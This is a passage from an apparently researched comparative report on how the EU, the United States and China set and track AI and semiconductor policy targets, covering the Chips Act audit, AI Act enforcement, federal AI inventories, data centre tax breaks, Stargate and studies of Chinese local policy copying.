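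A share of the world market is also hard for any government to control. Europe's chipmaking capacity grew by 63 per cent between 2012 and 2022, but its share of the world total fell because other regions grew faster. The auditors calculate that the EU would have to roughly quadruple its production capacity by 2030 to reach a 20 per cent share.

The announced funding for the Chips Act was at least €86 billion, of which the Commission is responsible for about €4.5 billion. Private companies are supposed to supply €43 billion and member states about €35 billion. The rest is to come from smaller EU funds and the private equity investment that the Commission expects them to attract. Member states give most of their share as subsidies for new factories. The Commission decides whether each subsidy is legal under EU competition rules, but it has no mandate to steer the subsidies towards the 20 per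 cent target. None of the member states the auditors visited had told the Commission how much they would contribute to the target.

The Commission also lacked complete figures for the national subsidies paid to chipmakers, and it tracked planned factories partly through press releases. The auditors found that only 13 of the 29 investments on its list were "first-of-a-kind" plants, the category that qualifies for subsidy under the Act. The states expected to give these 13 plants €26 billion, alongside €60 billion from private investors. The Commission had approved €10.2 billion in subsidies for four of them.

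Only two of the 13 projects would make chips below 5 nanometres, and the chipmaker had put both on hold by the time of the audit. These were evidently the two factories that Intel had planned for Magdeburg, in eastern Germany. Intel announced them in 2022, and in June 2023 it agreed with the German government to expand the project to more than €30 billion, including €9.9 billion in subsidies. Intel then ran into financial trouble, losing $16.6 billion in the third quarter of 2024 alone. It postponed the factories for two years in September 2024 and cancelled them in July 2025, together with a chip assembly plant in Poland. Its new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told staff that the company had invested too much, too soon, without enough demand.

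Germany's offer to cover about a third of the cost was not enough, because a subsidy does not bring a factory customers and Intel had too few for its existing factories. The German government had not yet paid the subsidy, so it lost far less than the announcement suggested. Magdeburg lost mainly the jobs and suppliers it expected, whereas Dongxihu district in Wuhan had put money into HSMC before the company's owner did.

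The loss of Magdeburg was a large setback for the EU target. At its announced size, the plant made up more than a third of the planned investment in all 13 plants and all of the planned production below 5 nanometres. The forecast of 11.7 per cent dates from two months before Intel's postponement, so it may now be too high. The auditors had warned that in an industry with so few large companies, the failure or delay of one project could significantly affect the whole strategy.

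The plan might have failed even with Intel. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, estimated in 2022 that Europe would need to invest $264 billion by 2030 to reach a 20 per cent share, and $66 billion just to keep 8 per cent. The Chips Act's €86 billion is much closer to the lower figure. The auditors cite industry forecasts that investment in European chipmaking will total €147 billion between 2024 and 2032, about 7 per cent of the world total.

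Member states also compete for the same few companies, and large states can offer the most. When the auditors searched for subsidies to ten chip companies up to January 2022, they found that France and Germany had given 83 per cent of the money. Some states use tax relief instead, and the Commission has no information about it. The Netherlands gave two semiconductor companies €3.1 billion in corporate tax reductions between 2018 and 2022, or about €620 million a year. EU funding for the entire Dutch chip industry averaged €66 million a year between 2015 and 2022. The auditors warn that uncoordinated tax breaks could set member states against each other and make the support less effective.

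The auditors found that EU-funded pilot lines, where companies can test new chips before mass production, were going well apart from some delays. The four approved factories should also add real capacity, and the Commission expects three of them to reach full output in 2029. The new capacity will mostly be in the kinds of chips that European car and machine makers already buy. These chips were in short supply during the pandemic, when the idea for the Act took hold, so the factories may be useful to Europe even if they do little for the official target.

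### How many firms use AI

The Digital Decade also has a goal for business use. Under the EU decision that created the goal, 75 per cent of firms should use at least one of cloud computing, data analytics and AI by 2030, so a firm that keeps its accounts in the cloud and has never used AI would count. The European Court of Auditors summarises the goal as 75 per cent of firms using AI, while the OECD describes it more loosely as 75 per cent of businesses using digital technologies "including cloud, data analytics and AI".

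On AI alone, the EU is a long way from 75 per cent. In surveys by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 20 per cent of firms with at least ten employees said they used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent in 2024. If the share kept rising by 6.5 points a year, it would reach about 52 per cent in 2030. It could well rise faster, since AI tools are improving and more ordinary office software includes them.

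The share of firms using AI in the 2025 survey ranged from 42 per cent in Denmark to about 5 per cent in Romania. AI use varied as much by firm size as by country, with 55 per cent of large firms using it and 17 per cent of small ones. Large firms make up only about 3 per cent of those surveyed, so even if all of them used AI, the EU figure would rise by little more than one percentage point. A larger rise depends on hundreds of thousands of small companies, which the Commission can reach only through national programmes and local advice centres. About two-thirds of member states told the OECD that they had measures to promote AI in firms, often as part of general help with digital technology.

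Eurostat's figure is better evidence than most adoption statistics because it comes from a regular survey with the same questions in every country, and local officials gain nothing by raising it. But it only measures whether a firm uses AI, so a firm that translates an occasional email with AI counts the same as one that has reorganised its production around it. It may also miss some use, because a manager answering the survey may not know that employees use AI on their own initiative. The "penetration rate" in China's AI Plus plan has the opposite weakness, since it could include phones whose AI functions nobody uses.

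### Who enforces the AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 is binding law, but it still depends on the member states to apply it. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. National authorities handle most other enforcement, including checks on "high-risk" systems such as software that ranks job applicants. Each state had to designate at least two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A notifying authority approves the organisations that test certain high-risk products before sale, and a market surveillance authority inspects products in use and can order companies to correct or withdraw them. States must also give these authorities adequate money and expert staff, and report on these resources to the Commission every two years.

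Some governments were ready. Spain set up a dedicated agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the Act was final. Denmark passed a law in spring 2025 that gave the work to existing bodies, led by its Agency for Digital Government. Many others missed the deadline, including Germany. The German government had chosen the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy, but had not passed the law that would give the agency its powers. It blamed the delay on the early federal election of February 2025. In September 2025, Italy divided the work between its digital and cybersecurity agencies, and Ireland designated 15 existing regulators, so its central bank, for example, would supervise AI in finance.

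Naming an authority costs a government very little, but hiring engineers who can examine an AI system is expensive because they could earn far more at the companies they would inspect. A member state that designated 15 authorities but hired no new staff would meet the requirement to name authorities without meeting the requirement to staff them. The states' reports on money and staff are therefore a better guide to enforcement than the list of authorities, provided that governments count only specialists actually at work, not vacant posts.

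The delays eventually changed the law's timetable. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Its main reasons were that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules for uses such as hiring and lending will now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The rules for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as machinery, will apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of one year.

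The Commission's case for the postponement was reasonable, because without standards companies could not be sure their products were legal, and inspectors in different countries might have judged the same product differently. But the postponement also spared governments the consequences of being late. The Commission can sue a member state that fails to apply EU law, but such cases often take years, and winning one would not have put trained inspectors in place by August 2026. Postponement was quicker, and it gave states until the end of 2027 to hire the staff they were supposed to have in 2025.

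## The United States: federal orders, state tax breaks and company pledges

Some EU governments missed binding deadlines for staffing their AI authorities, and American presidents have had similar trouble with their own agencies. Presidents have even less control over the states, which decide how to tax data centres, and the companies that build them.

### The first AI orders

President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI in 2019 and another on trustworthy government use of AI in 2020. Congress passed the AI in Government Act in December 2020. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, divided the three documents into 45 instructions. In October and November 2022 they searched public records for evidence that someone had carried out each one, giving agencies the benefit of the doubt where an instruction was vague.

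They could confirm that agencies had carried out 12 of the 45, or 27 per cent. (The study's text gives 11, but its percentages and other two counts imply 12.) Agencies had missed seven, and the researchers could not tell whether they had carried out the remaining 26. Some instructions only told an agency to "consider" something, which it could do without leaving a record, so the 26 should not count as failures. The deadlines are better evidence of failure. Agencies met none of the four set by the Act, including one for estimating how many AI specialists each agency needed.

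The leadership order also told agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI. Eighteen months after the deadline, only five of the 41 agencies that the researchers thought were covered had done so. The researchers had to estimate that number because the White House had not said which agencies the order covered and did not answer when they asked. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan, while the health department listed 11 relevant statutes and four planned regulatory actions. Both would count equally as published plans.

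The trustworthy-AI order required agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies, 168 had no inventory, although some small ones may have had no AI to report. The count most favourable to the government included only agencies already known to use AI, and 47 per cent of those had not published an inventory.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found better compliance a year later. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers 23 large civilian agencies. Ten had met all the AI requirements specific to them, 12 had met some and one was exempt. GAO looked only at large agencies and could ask them for documents, which probably explains much of the difference. But 15 of the agencies' 20 AI inventories had gaps or errors, and two listed systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

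GAO made 35 recommendations to fix this. Agencies had implemented four by July 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). One of the four is doubtful. GAO had asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies, to publish a roadmap of its AI guidance. In July 2024 GAO accepted President Biden's AI order of October 2023 as that roadmap because it listed OMB's tasks and deadlines. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the recommendation still counted as implemented.

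Biden's order contained more than 100 requirements for agencies and lasted 15 months. An agency that put off the work may have avoided unnecessary effort, which is a reason to respond slowly to any executive order. Still, much of the system survived the change of president. Trump kept the chief AI officers and the inventories. The inventories began under the 2020 order, and Congress has since written them into law. In July 2025 GAO counted 94 current AI requirements that applied across the government or affected all of it.

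### 3,611 uses of AI

By 2025 agencies were much better at publishing inventories. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, 105 per cent more than in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 41 agencies and a 69 per cent rise. Their totals for 2025 are about the same, but the growth rates differ because GovExec starts from 1,757 uses in 2024 and Brookings from roughly 2,130. GovExec's 2024 figure is probably an earlier and less complete tally.

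NASA accounts for a good part of the increase. It reported 18 AI uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). It had begun to list research projects it had previously left out. Excluding NASA from both years lowers the growth rate from 69 per cent to about 50 per cent.

Most of the entries are also not in regular use. According to Brookings, nearly 60 per cent of those with a known status were pilots or had not reached the pilot stage, and FedScoop reports that agencies had retired another 9 per cent. That leaves about a third, or roughly 1,100 systems, in operation. For the 2022 fiscal year, GAO found about 200 in operation among 1,200 listed. Even allowing for the later inventory's wider coverage, federal agencies are clearly using much more AI.

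The total of 3,611 leaves out some of the most common uses. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies do not have to list every use of ordinary commercial AI products separately. An agency that gives a chatbot to 20,000 employees might add nothing to the total, while one that tests 12 prototypes adds 12. An OMB official told a conference in 2026 that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees each. These few products may matter more than hundreds of inventory entries if staff use them, but the deployment figures measure only access.

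### Rules for high-impact uses

Federal agencies use some AI systems to help decide who gets a benefit or whom the police investigate. The Office of Management and Budget calls a system "high-impact" if its output is "the principal basis" for such a decision, and requires agencies to test it, assess its effects and monitor it. Agencies classified 445 uses as high-impact in 2025. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of those in operation lacked some of the required information on risks.

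Agencies had until April 2026 to bring high-impact systems into line with the rules or stop using them. FedScoop reports that several agencies revised their inventories around that date, and some removed the high-impact label. Removing the label ends the obligation at once, whereas testing a system takes staff and months of work. The label may have been wrong in some cases, and agencies can defend many of the changes under the definition because a human official usually makes the final decision. This is also a weakness in the definition, since a score that an investigator almost always follows may not formally count as the basis of the decision.

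The Biden administration had used a wider test, covering any system that significantly influenced a decision. Brookings matched 207 uses that agencies had flagged under that test to the 2025 inventory. Agencies kept 175 in the new high-impact category and downgraded 32, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, so most agencies did not use the narrower definition to escape the rules wholesale. But in August 2026 the government's personnel office said that AI tools supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably fell outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

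Agencies also lack people to do the checking. Brookings counted 318 federal job advertisements asking for AI skills in 2024, and only 160 for full-time posts from the start of 2025 to the spring of 2026. Specialists hired during Biden's recruitment drive were easy to dismiss because they were still on probation when the second Trump administration began to cut staff. Poor data and slow security approvals can hold agencies back even when they have money and ideas. The Department of Transportation blamed such "structural impediments to execution" in a compliance plan quoted by FedScoop.

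The Pentagon is outside the civilian inventory, but its record is similar. In 2022 it adopted a plan for responsible AI with 64 lines of work, which GAO reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post about the audit, reports that agencies had finished 35 of them, or 55 per cent, by April 2026. The Pentagon's own target was 76 per cent by the end of September 2025. One of the first tasks its branches completed was putting someone in charge of responsible AI. The central office that supports them had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

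### The AI Action Plan after a year

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which recommends actions to agencies on innovation, infrastructure and foreign policy. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* counts more than 90 actions and describes several that have become working programmes. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) divides the plan into 103 recommendations and checks the public evidence for each as of 27 August 2026. It found that seven were complete, 54 were partly implemented and nine were in progress. There was not enough public evidence to determine the status of the other 33.

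"Complete" here means that an agency had produced the document or programme the plan asked for, so even the seven counted as complete may not have achieved results. The table gives some of the think tank's findings on partly finished work.

| Aim | Done by late August 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres on federal land | Energy department chose four sites; a developer was negotiating a lease at one of them, in South Carolina | A finished data centre |
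| A stronger power grid | About $1.9 billion on offer for better transmission lines | New transmission capacity |
| Exports of American AI | 78 applications from companies | A named export package with financing |
| Computing for researchers | Access for more than 600 research teams | The proposed market in computing time |
| Better government purchasing | Shared buying tools and deals with AI suppliers | Evidence that agencies buy better AI |

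Agencies did best on tasks they could finish by issuing a document, and worst on those that needed builders, Congress or a foreign government to act. A year is a short time to build a power line, and the Wilson Center attributes the delays more to the general difficulty of building in America than to the administration. But some of the gaps are unrelated to construction. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) criticised agencies for not collecting lessons from their AI purchases, and the four agencies it examined included the one that runs the shared buying tools.

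Agencies had completed between 7 and 39 per cent of the 103 recommendations, depending on how many of the 33 unverifiable ones they had finished. Some of the work concerns national security and may be secret. The Wilson Center suggests that Congress require a regular public report on all 103 recommendations. This would narrow the range, but agencies might then prioritise the recommendations they could complete soonest.

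### How states pay for data centres

The federal government can offer its own land, but most data centres are built on private land, where state and local governments control zoning and much of the tax bill. In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress override some state AI laws but leave the states their zoning powers. States have mainly used their powers to attract data centres, most often through sales tax exemptions.

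At least 36 states exempt data centres from the state sales tax that companies normally pay on servers. To qualify, a company typically promises a minimum investment and, in many states, a minimum number of jobs. It can then buy servers, cooling equipment and sometimes electricity tax-free. Chinese cities more often pay subsidies from their budgets, where they are recorded as spending. An exemption is less visible because it only reduces revenue, and a legislature does not have to vote for it each year.

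Suppose a state with a 6 per cent sales tax attracts a data centre with $1.5 billion of equipment. Exempting the equipment from the tax saves the company $90 million. If the centre employs 100 people permanently, that is $900,000 per job. But servers last about five years. If the company replaces its equipment three times at the same price, the state forgoes $360 million over 20 years, or $3.6 million per job.

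Good Jobs First, a Washington research group that tracks business subsidies and opposes many of them, found in *Cloudy with a Loss of Spending Control* (2025) that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year in tax revenue. Within 23 months, Texas raised its estimate of what its exemption would cost in the 2025 fiscal year from $130 million to $1 billion. About a dozen states with exemptions published no total, and most did not name the companies that benefited, so voters there could not compare the cost with what the companies had built.

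Supporters of the exemptions reply that jobs are the wrong measure, because a data centre brings a very large investment, construction work and local property tax, and needs few public services. In the invented case, if the county taxes property at 1 per cent and the equipment loses its value evenly over five years, the county collects about $62 million in that time. This is a serious argument for the county, but the state bears the loss, giving up $90 million over the same five years.

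Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Its legislature's audit commission, JLARC, reported in 2024 that data centres supplied up to 31 per cent of local revenue. It estimated that the industry supported 74,000 jobs in the state, mainly in construction. The state's tax exemption for data centres cost $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year.

Whether that was a good bargain depends on how many data centres would have come anyway. JLARC estimated in 2019 that 90 per cent of the investment by exempted companies would not have come to Virginia without the tax break. The economist Timothy Bartik, who reviewed research on business incentives of all kinds, put the share of decisions that they change at between 2 and 25 per cent. The difference is enormous. Take 20 of the invented data centres, and count only their first purchase of equipment:

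| Share attracted by the exemption | Centres that would have come anyway | Tax really lost | Extra jobs | Cost per extra job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | $180 million | 1,800 | $100,000 |
| 25% | 15 | $1.35 billion | 500 | $2.7 million |

Data centres can serve customers from far away, so taxes probably influence where they locate more than they do for most businesses, and the true figure for Virginia may well be closer to JLARC's. But the data centres Virginia attracts with its exemption would often have been built in another state. Because 36 states offer similar exemptions, each has a reason to keep its own as long as its neighbours do, and the country as a whole gets few extra data centres for the tax revenue given up.

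Some states have begun to limit or reconsider their tax breaks. Minnesota ended its exemption for data centres' electricity in 2025, but the same law extended the exemption for equipment to 35 years. In January 2026 Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, called for the repeal of the state's exemption, and in February Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, proposed a two-year pause on new tax breaks. The two chambers of Virginia's legislature disagreed over a Senate plan to end the state's exemption in 2027. Lawmakers in New York, Georgia and other states introduced bills to temporarily ban new data centres.

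Local opposition has had more immediate effects than these proposals. Residents object mainly to higher electricity bills, water use and noise. Data Center Watch, which tracks the opposition, counted $98 billion of projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. That total includes projects that were only postponed, and some of the developers have probably built elsewhere. Companies have noticed the opposition, and in January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay its full electricity costs and not to ask towns to reduce its property taxes, though the promise did not cover state sales tax.

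### Stargate

On 21 January 2025 the heads of OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate. It was to invest $500 billion in AI data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion "immediately". The federal government contributed no money. Elon Musk, who runs a competitor to OpenAI, said the partners did not have the money.

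The partners had not claimed to have the money already. SoftBank and OpenAI would reportedly contribute $19 billion each, but OpenAI was losing billions a year and would first have to raise its share. The rest was to come from other investors and from lenders, who would decide on funding site by site. The figures below come from the companies' own announcements in the first nine months and show the pledge separately from what followed.

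| Measure | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | $500 billion, later given as 10 gigawatts of power as well | January 2025 |
| Money raised for buildings at the first site | About $15 billion | May 2025 |
| Planned at all named American sites | Nearly 7 gigawatts, over $400 billion | September 2025 |
| Planned at the first site, in Abilene, Texas | 1.2 gigawatts | Second phase under construction from March 2025 |
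| Open in Abilene | Two of eight buildings, designed for a little over 0.2 gigawatts | September 2025 |

Eight months after the announcement, Stargate had opened buildings with about 2 per cent of the power it had promised. The pledge did not prompt their construction, which the developer, Crusoe, had begun in June 2024, seven months before the White House event. The 2 per cent figure also comes from early in a four-year programme. Crusoe planned to connect the other six buildings by mid-2026, which would increase the site's power about sixfold.

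In September 2025 OpenAI said it expected to secure the full $500 billion and 10 gigawatts by the end of the year, ahead of schedule. "Secure" meant reaching agreements on sites and with partners, and many of these agreements depended on money still to come. OpenAI had reportedly agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years, far more than its revenue at the time could cover. Adding up such announcements can also count the same money twice, because Oracle would use OpenAI's payments to fund its spending on the data centres.

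Plans for individual sites can change too. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand Abilene beyond 1.2 gigawatts. Other companies wanted the space, so this reduced Stargate's planned capacity more than the country's. A national estimate should therefore be based on the buildings and their power supply, regardless of which company announced them.

### From Foxconn to Microsoft in Wisconsin

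A pledge by Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer that assembles iPhones, failed in the village of Mount Pleasant in south-eastern Wisconsin, and another company built on the land. Foxconn said in July 2017 that it would invest $10 billion in a factory for large display screens and create up to 13,000 jobs. President Trump announced the deal at the White House and later called the project the "eighth wonder of the world". Wisconsin offered nearly $3 billion, mostly in tax credits that the state would pay out in cash.

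Foxconn never built the display factory. It changed its plans several times, put up some smaller buildings and missed its hiring minimums for 2018 and 2019, so the state refused to pay the credits for those years. In 2021 the two sides replaced the contract with one for 1,454 jobs, which cut the promised investment by 93 per cent, to $672 million, and the maximum credits by 97 per cent, to $80 million.

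Wisconsin lost far less than the subsidy figure first announced because it had agreed to pay only after Foxconn hired and invested. The local governments took a greater risk by borrowing to buy land, including people's homes, and to build roads and water pipes before the company had built anything. A clause protected them by requiring Foxconn to pay property tax from 2023 as if its site were worth at least $1.4 billion, whatever it built there.

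Microsoft began buying land in the area in 2023, the same year Wisconsin introduced its own sales-tax exemption for data centres. It pledged $3.3 billion in 2024 and raised the total to more than $7 billion in September 2025. By then it had nearly finished the first of two AI data centres, which it planned to open in early 2026. Microsoft needed a large, flat site with roads, water and strong power connections, so some of what the village had spent for Foxconn proved useful. Nobody had planned this in 2017, and Mount Pleasant had to wait six years for a buyer whose industry happened to be booming.

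The village got its investment but far fewer jobs than Foxconn had promised. Microsoft expected to employ about 500 people at the first data centre and about 800 once the second was open, which is 6 per cent of Foxconn's figure. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a plan for another data centre in Caledonia, the next village to the north, after residents objected.

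## What the cases share and whether they are typical

Mount Pleasant and Wuhan's Dongxihu district both spent public money relying on a company's promise. The seven cases also share other features, although they come from very different political systems.

| Case | Who set the goal | Who paid | What officials or firms counted | Who checked | Where the figure shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2017 AI plan | State Council, then provinces | Mostly local governments and firms | Size of the core AI industry | A ministry's research institute; local governments for their own totals | It grew, probably helped by a wider definition |
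| Research tax cut and patent subsidies | Central ministries; local governments for patents | Governments, through lost tax and cash | Research as a share of sales; number of patents | Tax offices, auditors hired by the firm, the patent office | Between reported and real research; between all patents and novel ones |
| Computing centres | Central ministries and local governments | Local governments, state-owned firms, private investors | Centres, racks and EFLOPS | Ministries, with no common measure of use | Between installed capacity and utilisation |
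| Chip factories in Wuhan and Hefei | A district and a company; a city | The district and unpaid builders; the city and later investors | Planned investment; later, output and share value | Almost nobody in Wuhan at first; outside investors in Hefei | Between pledge and disbursement in Wuhan; Hefei's stake grew |
| AI Plus | State Council | Local governments and firms | "Penetration" of devices and agents; maximum subsidies | Central planners, without a published definition | Unknown, because few payments are public |
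| European Union | Commission and member states | Mostly national governments and companies | Euros, share of the chip market, authorities named | European Court of Auditors | Between the announced sum and firm commitments |
| United States | White House, states and companies | Mostly companies; states through lost tax | Dollars pledged, AI uses listed, orders carried out | GAO, outside researchers, state contracts | Between pledge and construction; between order and compliance |

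Whoever announced the figure usually controlled little of the money. The EU had committed only a small part of the gigafactory money, and Stargate's partners still had to find most of theirs. Figures can also be unreliable when the government funds the goal itself. The Chinese government gives up revenue through the research tax cut, but reported research rose much faster than real research because firms supplied the figures and benefited from them.

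Independent auditors exposed many of the gaps in Europe and the United States. China's National Audit Office also publishes critical reports, but economists needed tax records from hundreds of thousands of firms to find the relabelled research, and no published national figure for AI chip use has a clear method. Because the size of the known gaps depends partly on how hard someone looked for them, it is a poor way to compare the three systems.

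### Where the three systems differ

The cases only partly fit the simple summary that Chinese localities build too much of whatever their superiors count, EU states deliver late or spend too little, and American figures depend on companies' plans.

Computing centres and patents fit the claim about China best. The research tax cut fits less well, because firms raised their research spending figures largely by relabelling other costs. Hefei doesn't fit at all, since it stayed with a loss-making chipmaker for years. Property investors, who had no superiors to please, also joined the rush to build data centres. A more accurate claim is that Chinese localities and firms oversupply whatever is measured and rewarded, by the easiest means available. Firms can do this for research spending by changing their accounts, while a city has to build a data centre to get the credit.

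The claim about the EU fails because some member states named their AI Act authorities on time, and American agencies also missed legal deadlines. Germany offered Intel a large subsidy, but the factory failed for lack of customers. Governments elsewhere underfund their plans too. In 2022, Congress authorised $10 billion over five years for regional technology hubs, but it had appropriated only about $1 billion by January 2026, according to Progressive Policy Institute's *What America's Governors and Mayors Can Learn from China's Local-Facing Investment Strategy* (2026).

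American investment figures depend on companies' plans, as Stargate and Foxconn show, but the federal count of AI uses depends on what agencies choose to list, as NASA's sudden jump showed. The EU depends on companies too, since Intel's withdrawal removed all its planned production of the most advanced chips. Five of the seven cases are Chinese, so any contrast between the systems rests on one broad case each for Europe and America.

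### Where Chinese policies begin

The Chinese cases may be unusual, because journalists and researchers tend to write about scandals, empty buildings and spectacular successes. There is little broader research to compare them with. *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau, 2026) describes the systematic study of China's industrial policy as still in its infancy. Two recent studies help because they cover nearly all the policy documents that Chinese governments have published.

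Luo and colleagues collected policy names from the 2004–2020 annual reports in which prefectures list the policies they carried out the year before. They kept only names specific enough to identify a policy, such as "river chief scheme" but not "promoting environmental protection". This gave them 115,679 policies. They then searched for each name in 3.7 million documents going back to 1980 and treated the first government to use it as the policy's origin.

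By this method, 82 per cent of the policies began locally. About a quarter of those later became national policies or pilots, and almost a third never spread beyond the place that introduced them. But the method traces policies by name, so a city that invents its own name for something Beijing asked for can look like the originator. A local project can also look like a central one if a province renames it after a new central plan. When the researchers took policy names from document titles instead, the share that began in Beijing rose from 18 to 36 per cent, which still left most policies beginning locally.

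Beijing's influence grew after 2013, soon after Xi Jinping took power. The share of an average prefecture's policies that the central government had already promoted rose from about 30 per cent before then to 42 per cent between 2013 and 2020. Local versions also came to resemble the central text about twice as closely. A typical central policy used to reach about 10 prefectures within three years, but after 2013 it reached nearly 30, according to SCCEI's *The Consequences of Policy Centralization in China*, a Stanford brief on the study. That is still fewer than one in ten of China's 333 prefectures. AI seems to have spread further than most central priorities, since 119 cities name it in their current five-year plans, although adopting an industry is broader than adopting a single policy.

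The researchers also measured what earned local leaders promotion. For each locally invented policy, they divided the number of prefectures that eventually adopted it by the leader's place in the order of adoption. If 100 prefectures adopted a policy, the first leader to adopt it scored 100, the second 50 and the last 1. A leader's average score across these policies measured innovation, and the same calculation for central policies measured compliance.

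Before 2013, a leader whose innovation score was one standard deviation higher was 8.2 per cent more likely to be promoted, while compliance made no difference. After 2013, innovation no longer helped, and a leader whose compliance score was one standard deviation higher was 7.8 per cent more likely to be promoted. For a leader with an even chance of promotion, that is an increase from 50 to about 54 per cent. The pattern held after controlling for local economic growth. It is a correlation, and ambitious officials may both follow Beijing quickly and win promotion for other reasons, but it supports the view that copying a central priority has become the safer career choice. Neither score was significantly linked to corruption investigations, so the data give less support to Xie's warning that a half-hearted response can bring one.

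### Whether central direction makes policy worse

For policies that promoted particular industries, Luo and colleagues scored how well each industry suited a city before the policy began, using either the previous decade of business investment there or the strength of the local suppliers. If an industry attracted 4 per cent of investment in one city and 2 per cent elsewhere, its investment score in that city was 2. Industries that Beijing had endorsed scored 18 to 22 per cent lower than those that local governments had chosen themselves. The gap was the same among policies that offered subsidies, so policies that supported Beijing's choices only on paper do not explain it.

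Policies that suited the city worked better. An investment score one standard deviation higher went with 29 per cent more industrial output after the policy began, and the same difference in supplier score went with 8 per cent more. The conclusion that top-down policies are less effective rests on this result and their lower scores. But scores vary so widely that the typical top-down policy was only about a tenth of a standard deviation less suitable, which implies roughly 1 to 2.5 per cent less output.

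Even a small difference adds up over thousands of policies. The working paper estimates that centralisation since 2013 has cost 580 billion yuan of industrial output a year, against a gain of 121 billion because rival officials became more willing to adopt each other's ideas. In a February 2026 summary, Luo and colleagues put the lost output at 400 billion and the lost patents at about 750 a year, compared with 10,486 in the working paper. The estimates differ so much that the totals are little more than rough guesses, though both versions put the cost at more than four times the benefit.

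The calculation also leaves out the value of national security, a large part of Beijing's reason for wanting its own AI chips. The suitability score is backward-looking, so a memory-chip factory in Hefei would probably have scored badly in 2016, when the city had no established memory-chip industry. The policy data end in 2020, before AI Plus and the rush to build AI computing centres.

### Why cities pick the same industries

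In *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, Fang, Li and Lu (2025) used language models to read 3 million government documents from 2000 to 2022 and identified about 768,000 meant to shape particular industries. To catch fabricated answers, they compared several models' answers to the most important questions and checked that quoted passages appeared in the documents. The central government issued 13 per cent of the industrial policy documents, provinces 45 per cent and cities 39 per cent, according to SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*. Subsidies appeared in 48 per cent of city documents and 25 per cent of central ones.

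Fang and colleagues also found that 2013 was a turning point. Before then, cities' choice of industries had little connection with Beijing's once the researchers allowed for what the province wanted, but afterwards the connection became clear. Two teams found the same date by different methods, which is reassuring, but both relied on published documents, so any gaps in those documents would affect both findings.

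To measure copying, the researchers compared the industries that cities in the same province supported. Two cities with no industries in common score 0, and two with identical lists score 1. If each supports 20 industries and they share 15, they score 0.75. Average similarity rose considerably over the period. Copying may not explain the whole increase, because governments issued more industrial policies over time, and longer lists overlap more even if cities choose at random.

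Cities whose lists resembled their neighbours' also did more of their trade within the city, judging by tax invoices from 2014 to 2018. This may be a sign of local protectionism, as Fang and colleagues think, but two cities that make the same products also have less reason to trade with each other.

Some copying comes from officials moving between cities. When a mayor or Party secretary moved, the new city tended to take up industries that the old one had supported. Fang and colleagues also attribute copying to competition between cities for the same companies. Luo and colleagues, however, found that close rivals for promotion were slightly less likely to copy each other. A one-standard-deviation rise in rivalry lowered the chance by 1.2 per cent. The findings probably differ because adopting a rival's invention makes the rival look good, while adopting one of Beijing's priorities does not.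 Rivalry therefore gives officials little reason to avoid AI.

The researchers ranked cities by when they first supported an industry, and found that late imitators did worse. Early cities attracted more new capital, and their firms' revenue and profits rose. In late cities, firms gained less or lost revenue and profit. Late cities did not attract significantly fewer new firms, but the firms had less capital. The governments of late cities were also less likely to choose an industry in which the city already had an advantage, and relied more on simple tools such as subsidies and cheap land.

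Fang and colleagues suggest two reasons: the industry may already have too many firms by the time the late cities arrive, or those cities may carry out the policy badly. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they call their findings "only descriptive". A late city may also enter when the market is already cooling, whatever its policy.

On this evidence, AI is a fairly typical example of how Chinese cities have chosen industries since 2013. Late-adopting cities also typically turn to subsidies first, as districts did with OpenClaw. SCCEI reports that policy tools encouraging many new firms were associated with lower productivity, while research support and equity investment were associated with higher productivity. But neither study can show whether the gap between pledged and used capacity is typical, because policy documents do not record what a city later paid or whether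 anyone used what it built.

### When overbuilding pays

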